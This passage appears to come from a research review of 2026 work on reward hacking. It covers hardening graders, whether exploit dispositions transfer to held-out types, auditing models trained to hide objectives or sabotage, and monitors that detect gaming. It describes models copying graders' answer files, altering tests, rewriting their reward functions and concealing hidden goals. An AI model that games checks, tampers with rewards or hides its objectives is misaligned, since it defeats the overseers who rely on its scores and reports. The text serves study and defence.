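Access to the grader's code can also help. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a procedure that has one agent attack a task and another repair it. When attackers could read the verifier, they repeatedly found difficult exploits that attackers without access didn't reliably find. The procedure removes access for the last few rounds to test whether the repaired task resists attack under more realistic conditions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) also gives its attacker the code and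 prompts it to look for exploits. According to Rajan, that method reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9 to 12.1 percent.

A category name can't replace information about a particular grader. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes exploits that would work on almost any task, such as editing the grader, from those that depend on how one task measures success. In one example, a model has to learn new classes of images without forgetting the old ones. A model that forgets nothing gets the same score as one that never learned anything it could forget. To recognize this exploit, a reviewer has to know what real progress on the task looks like.

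### Deliberately wrong answers

Rajan also tested graders with a method that resembles HAZOP, using a program rather than having a model search for exploits. The program damaged correct answers to scientific tasks in fixed ways, such as rescaling the numbers, shuffling rows or cutting off the end. It then submitted 780 damaged answers to the graders of 40 tasks.

Five graders accepted answers that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when other required numbers were missing. Language models attacking the graders had found none of these flaws. A more persistent attacker, with up to an hour per task and instructions to try at least three families of attack, had failed on all 61 tasks it finished, including four of the five with these flawed graders.

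The fixed operations worked like guide words here and found gaps that a free search had missed. However, this attacker couldn't read the tests. A grader that accepts a damaged correct answer may also be hard to exploit in practice, since an agent without the correct answer can't damage it. Still, the designer can use the method to see exactly what her grader fails to check.

### What audits leave for training

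Some developers now look for exploits before training starts. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes cleaning a program's version history when it could contain the solution, removing other files that might give the answer away, and isolating each task from hidden test data. It also describes blocking certain actions with rules based on exploits already seen. For problems like these, an entry on a list can be specific enough, because anyone can check whether the old versions contain the answer.

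*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a family of Xiaomi models, describes agents repeatedly searching for ways to exploit the environments, with repairs between rounds. The developers kept checking during training because the model might discover shortcuts that the earlier search missed. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the final run. The developers also gave those attempts no reward, so the low rate can't be credited to the search alone.

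*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers also audited their environments before training, but that "the real test came during training". During the run, they made 305 fixes in 114 collections of environments. Some of these fixes were for broken tasks, such as ones with no problem statement, rather than exploits. The team grouped the problems by mechanism instead of by environment, which should make the results easier to use on the next project.

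I found no audit from 2026 that ran the same searcher on the same environments with and without a list of categories. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places known weaknesses in tasks and tests whether warnings, ranging from vague to explicit, stop agents from cheating. A researcher could adapt this design by asking agents to find the weaknesses, giving groups of agents hints that range from vague to explicit, and allowing each group the same number of attempts. The researcher should count the different mechanisms they find as well as the exploitable tasks, since a list might lead agents to more kinds of weakness without increasing the number of tasks they can exploit.

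## Testing goal hypotheses stated broadly and narrowly

An audit before training can close some loopholes. If the trained model then uses a few that remain open, the designer will want to know what else it might do. The hypothesis that it exploits whatever it can fits everything she has seen, so she needs a test that the hypothesis could fail.

One option is to train a model on some types of exploit and test it on others. A general disposition to use loopholes should carry over to the new types, provided the model can find them, but a separate habit for each exploit type shouldn't. A model that uses none of the new exploits might lack either the disposition or the ability, so the test also has to measure ability.

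### Thirteen exploit types in training, thirteen held out

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment of this kind, with flawed checkers like those in the group's forecasting study. The researchers wrote roughly 750 programming problems covering 26 exploit types. A separate "secure" checker tests whether a program actually solves the problem. Some exploits are as simple as inserting a particular comment, while others are difficult for the best open models.

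The researchers first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3, Alibaba's family of open models. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers thought such a prompt was too unlike ordinary training, so they switched to fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished examples. They trained the models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types, both with and without an instruction to look for exploits. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's family of open models, and the numbers in model names are sizes in billions of parameters.

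| Model after fine-tuning | Held-out exploits used when told to look | Held-out exploits used when not told |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were about equally good at finding the new exploits when asked, so a difference in ability doesn't explain why they behaved so differently when not asked. Without the instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited the checkers about 70 percent as often as it did with the instruction, while Qwen did so less than 15 percent as often.

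The hypothesis that fine-tuning taught thirteen separate habits does not fit either model well. Fine-tuning improved Qwen's results on the held-out exploit types when the prompt asked for exploits, so Qwen had learned something that carried over, but it seems to have been a skill that Qwen seldom used unless asked. GPT-OSS improved with or without the instruction, as we would expect if it had learned a broader disposition to exploit. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen learned to exploit so slowly in reinforcement learning because it seldom tried exploits unless asked.

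The 25 percent average doesn't show how broad the disposition is. GPT-OSS might have used every held-out type about a quarter of the time, or three of the 13 nearly always and the rest never. According to EleutherAI, fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. There were exceptions, including one type that Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B could find only after fine-tuning.

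Some apparent exploits may also have been accidents, since a genuine attempt with a bug can pass a checker that tests too little. But Qwen 3 32B was tested with the same checkers, and its rate stayed below 5 percent. Accidents could explain the gap only if GPT-OSS wrote many more programs with bugs that the checkers missed.

### What the hints leave open

As in the forecasting study, each problem contains a hint about its exploit. The researchers tried to make the hints look like ordinary specifications, logs or error messages. Without the hints, a model might fail to exploit a checker only because it had no way to discover the flaw.

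However, the hints also allow another explanation of the transfer. All 13 types in training could have taught the model to find the passage about how the checker works and write code that fits it. A model that learned this routine would use the held-out types even if it had no tendency to search for loopholes. Where a hint looks like a specification, the model might even think the user wants the exploit.

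| What training left behind | Held-out types with hints | Held-out types without hints |
|---|---|---|
| A separate habit for each trained type | No exploits | No exploits |
| A routine of following hints about the checker | Exploits | No exploits |
| A disposition to use any loophole it finds | Exploits | Exploits, if it can find the flaws unaided |

EleutherAI's results are evidence against separate habits, but they can't distinguish the other two rows because the hints were always present. A researcher could remove the hints from the test problems and again run each model with and without the instruction to look for exploits. If GPT-OSS still found exploits when asked but stopped using them when not asked, the hints would probably explain most of the transfer. If it couldn't find exploits even when asked, the test would show nothing about its disposition.

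Transfer to held-out types also shows more when those types differ more from the ones in training. If deleting a failing test and weakening it counted as two types, a model that went from one to the other would have generalized only a little. All 26 of EleutherAI's types are weaknesses in program checkers. Even without the hints, the experiment would support only a disposition to exploit such checkers, and it would give little reason to expect the same model to flatter users or exploit a physics simulator.

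### Larger gaps between training and test

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues adapted two of their settings from a 2024 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which the training and test tasks had less in common. The training tasks rewarded mild exploits, such as agreeing with a person's mistaken belief, while the test tasks allowed more serious ones. In each round of training, GPT-3.5 wrote five answers to every question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. It therefore learned from its own exploits, whereas EleutherAI's models imitated examples they were given.

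After 15 rounds, exploits were on average 2.6 times as frequent across the four held-out tasks. The increase was 19 percentage points on a task where the model could choose a program that did nothing but pass the given tests, but only 1 point on a task where the model was an email assistant that could hide a complaint about itself. GPT-3.5 also reasoned more often about how someone would evaluate its answer, which could carry over from one exploit to another. The tasks were multiple choice, with the exploit among the options, so the experiment tested the model's willingness to use an exploit much more than its ability to find one.

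Carson Denison and colleagues tested a larger step the same year by training language models in a series of environments that became easier and easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, although nothing in training had taught them to. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this happened in less than 1 percent of cases in the held-out environments, and neither retraining against gaming nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. The same review cautions that such a series of environments is artificial and may not arise in ordinary training.

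Even a rate this low can be strong evidence of transfer. If trained models rewrote their reward once in 200 attempts and untrained ones once in 100,000, a single case would favor transfer by 500 to 1. But the same rate is strong evidence against the hypothesis that these models tamper with their reward whenever they can, because they almost never did so when they could.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for transfer from ordinary training by comparing four pairs of open models. One model in each pair had received additional reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, much of it on mathematics and programming. In every pair, the model with this additional training gamed its specifications more often, by 32 to 170 percent. Averaged over the models, the rate rose in seven of the eight settings, by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

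The rise outside coding and the large difference between coding and other settings fit a disposition that is stronger in coding but not confined to it. The researchers couldn't inspect the training, so they don't know whether it rewarded exploits that later carried over or taught a style of reasoning that leads to exploits on its own. Some of the earlier models were also too weak to exploit the more complicated settings.

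The researchers also varied how long the models could reason. More reasoning should make exploits rarer if they are "instinctual" and the models' reasoning is mostly well-meaning, but more common if they are deliberate. Neither hypothesis fits all the results. All six models tested exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. But each model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced exploits, and the two Claude models had their highest rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning.

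### A model with a known objective

In these experiments, nobody knew for certain what objectives the models had. To test whether investigators can identify a model's objective, researchers have built models with a known objective and hidden it from the investigators. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model that exploited the biases of reward models while concealing that it did so. A reward model is a program that scores answers during training in place of human ratings. Four teams investigated the language model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

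In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model in three stages. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for needless decimal places or for answers that end with a film recommendation. They then had it write several answers to each question, scored them by how many applicable biases they exploited, and trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answers. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective.

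Like Marks and colleagues, they held out five biases from the second stage, which rewarded 46 others. They removed any data in which a held-out bias appeared or could have applied. The model still exploited the held-out biases more often after this stage.

This is good evidence that the model didn't just learn 46 separate habits. It had already learned about the held-out biases from the documents, so it knew what a reward model would like without a hint in the question. Training then rewarded it only for exploiting the other biases, but it began to exploit the five held-out ones more often too. When the researchers trained another version of the model to imitate high-scoring answers, the behavior didn't transfer to the held-out biases. The training method may therefore affect whether a model learns habits or something broader, although imitation did produce transfer in EleutherAI's GPT-OSS.

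An investigator who noticed only the decimal places could have described them accurately, but that description wouldn't have led her to expect film recommendations. The hypothesis "It games its score" would have been consistent with both behaviors without predicting either. The hypothesis that the model does whatever reward models score highly is more useful, because anyone with the list of biases can work out what the model should do in a new case, including cases that involve the five biases left out of training.

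The researchers also looked for a common cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or encouraged people to vote, which suggests a shared mechanism produces these habits. But the researchers had picked this feature from the 20 most active ones, and in the original model it responded mainly to technical and scientific text. They didn't run another contest between teams, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

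### How exact a guess must be

AuditBench turns this kind of investigation into a repeatable test with an explicit standard for a correct answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behavior in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. An AI agent questions one model at a time and then makes up to ten guesses about its hidden behavior. Another language model judges whether any of the guesses is right.

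The instructions tell the agent to name the specific behavior and what triggers it, or to state that the behavior is always present, and add that "vague or over-broad descriptions do not count". Another prompt in the benchmark gives "The model is biased" as an example of a bad answer and, as an example of a good one, a description of a model that inserts arguments for nuclear energy into unrelated conversations. Like the judge in Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark, the judge here sees the true behavior, but it is told to be strict rather than generous.

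Allowing ten guesses makes the standard easier to meet than it looks. If the guesses don't overlap and each covers an equal share of the possibilities, the ten together provide log₂(10), or about 3.3, fewer bits of information than a single guess would. The agent also isn't penalized for the nine wrong guesses, but a designer choosing a repair would need to know which of the ten to believe.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of its investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having another language model write many varied passages for the model under test to continue.

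Agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for sycophancy, a standard category, even when transcript summaries described the behavior directly. To avoid such mistakes, agents are instructed to compare a suspected trigger with close alternatives. For example, an agent that finds a model critical of a law on AI should also ask about laws in other fields. The answers help distinguish a general dislike of regulation from skepticism about AI regulation, the behavior that Sheshadri and colleagues had planted.

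Some agents also received summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in prewritten scenarios, many of them about high-stakes sabotage. The summaries had mixed effects.

| Hidden behavior | Found with ordinary conversation | Found with Petri's summaries as well |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |
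| All 14 behaviors | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of them used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents hardly ever raised. The scenarios helped agents notice one behavior they usually missed, but left them less time for another they would probably have found on their own.

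A broader question is easier to answer correctly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor had to decide only whether each of five models was a saboteur. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic but not to hide it. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. There are 32 ways to label five models as saboteurs or not, so this answer contains at most 5 bits of information, and it doesn't identify what any saboteur does.

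The auditor still needed to see particular acts to reach that answer. An automated agent had produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The two harmless models also misbehaved in various ways, so average misbehavior scores didn't distinguish the other saboteurs from them. The auditor caught those saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts, some of which contained unmistakable sabotage. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an earlier agent that found 7 of 10 behaviors planted in test models.

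### Monitors with and without a list

Designers who monitor a model for exploits can likewise give the monitor a list of categories or only a general definition. Deshpande and colleagues told the language models in their benchmark that reward hacking means exploiting the evaluation instead of solving the problem. They added four examples: changing tests, hardcoding answers, manipulating the execution environment, and exploiting loopholes in how success is measured. They didn't give any model the list of 54 subcategories, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

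GPT-5.2, the best detector, scored 45 percent when it judged each transcript alone and 63 percent when it compared several. The score averages performance on hacked and harmless transcripts, and missed hacks and false alarms both lower it. If half the transcripts were hacked, a detector that never flagged anything would score 33 percent, so 45 percent is a weak result. Both conditions used the same definition, so the improvement came from comparing transcripts.

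The detectors described exploits of test suites fairly well but did much worse with padded style, leaked information and the misuse of tools. Deshpande and colleagues attribute this to the difference between mechanical exploits and those that require an understanding of what the user intended. The prompt may be another reason, because two of its four examples concern tests and none mentions style or leaked information. These examples may have led the detectors to look for some exploits and overlook others.

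A more detailed definition might help with this. The researchers found that it made the detectors' descriptions match the correct categories more often. But the detectors also labeled some exploits as merely poor engineering, and continued to do so with a more directed prompt.

A fair comparison would give the same detector the same transcripts with three different prompts: a general definition, the definition with a full list of categories, and the definition with the list minus one category. The full list might improve detection overall. The shortened list would show whether the detector misses the omitted category more often than it would with no list, as people overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree.

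Results for separate categories also depend on how researchers labeled the examples. Quan and colleagues combined several datasets in RH-Detect and had to convert the labels to one set of categories. In one dataset, they labeled examples with certain style keywords as style and all the others as evaluation gaming. In another, they labeled every example as extraction of the answer key. A monitor's apparent weakness in one category could therefore partly reflect how they sorted the examples.

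Fixed rules are more consistent than a language model's judgment, but they may miss strategies their author didn't anticipate, as Thaman concedes about the rules in his Reward Hacking Benchmark. In one run, o3 was supposed to extract certain records from a large log, but it found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. The rules caught this because they flag any attempt to read the grader's files, but they could have missed an equally effective shortcut somewhere Thaman hadn't thought to protect.

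He checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits, but that sample is too small to show how many the rules miss. If 2 percent of unflagged runs contained an exploit, more than a third of samples of 50 would contain none. A model with a recorded exploit rate of 3 percent would then have about two missed exploits for every three recorded ones.

Rules about particular acts can also catch behavior that isn't specification gaming. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any forbidden change to the tests as reward hacking, even if the model also submits a correct program. This matches a policy the model receives in some conditions, which forbids such changes whatever the result. But under the general definition, a model that does the task properly hasn't gamed anything. The study also uses a second method that judges the submitted work,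 and the two can disagree.

A monitor could instead look for a stated plan to exploit, whatever the exploit is. In Thaman's benchmark, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72 percent of exploit episodes. The other 28 percent had none, and in EleutherAI's forecasting experiment, early exploits often followed from innocent-looking reasoning.

### Forbidding an exploit by name

Instructions to a model can also be specific or general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit that each setting measured. For instance, they told a customer service model not to share its rating link only with satisfied customers. These instructions reduced exploits in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploits nearly disappeared in a setting where models could log invalid sales to reach a quota, but fell much less in programming tasks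 with a faulty test.

The study didn't compare these instructions with a general one such as "don't cheat". METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, but that was a different test, so it doesn't show that specific instructions work better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect weaker effects in real use, where developers wouldn't know every exploit they needed to forbid.

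Their measurements also can't show why the instructions worked. A model that had misunderstood the task might stop exploiting once told what was wrong, while a model disposed to raise its score by any available route might switch to an exploit nobody mentioned. Each setting measured the exploit that the instruction prohibited, so both models could look equally improved. To tell them apart, a researcher could build tasks with two loopholes, forbid one by name, and count how often each model uses the other.
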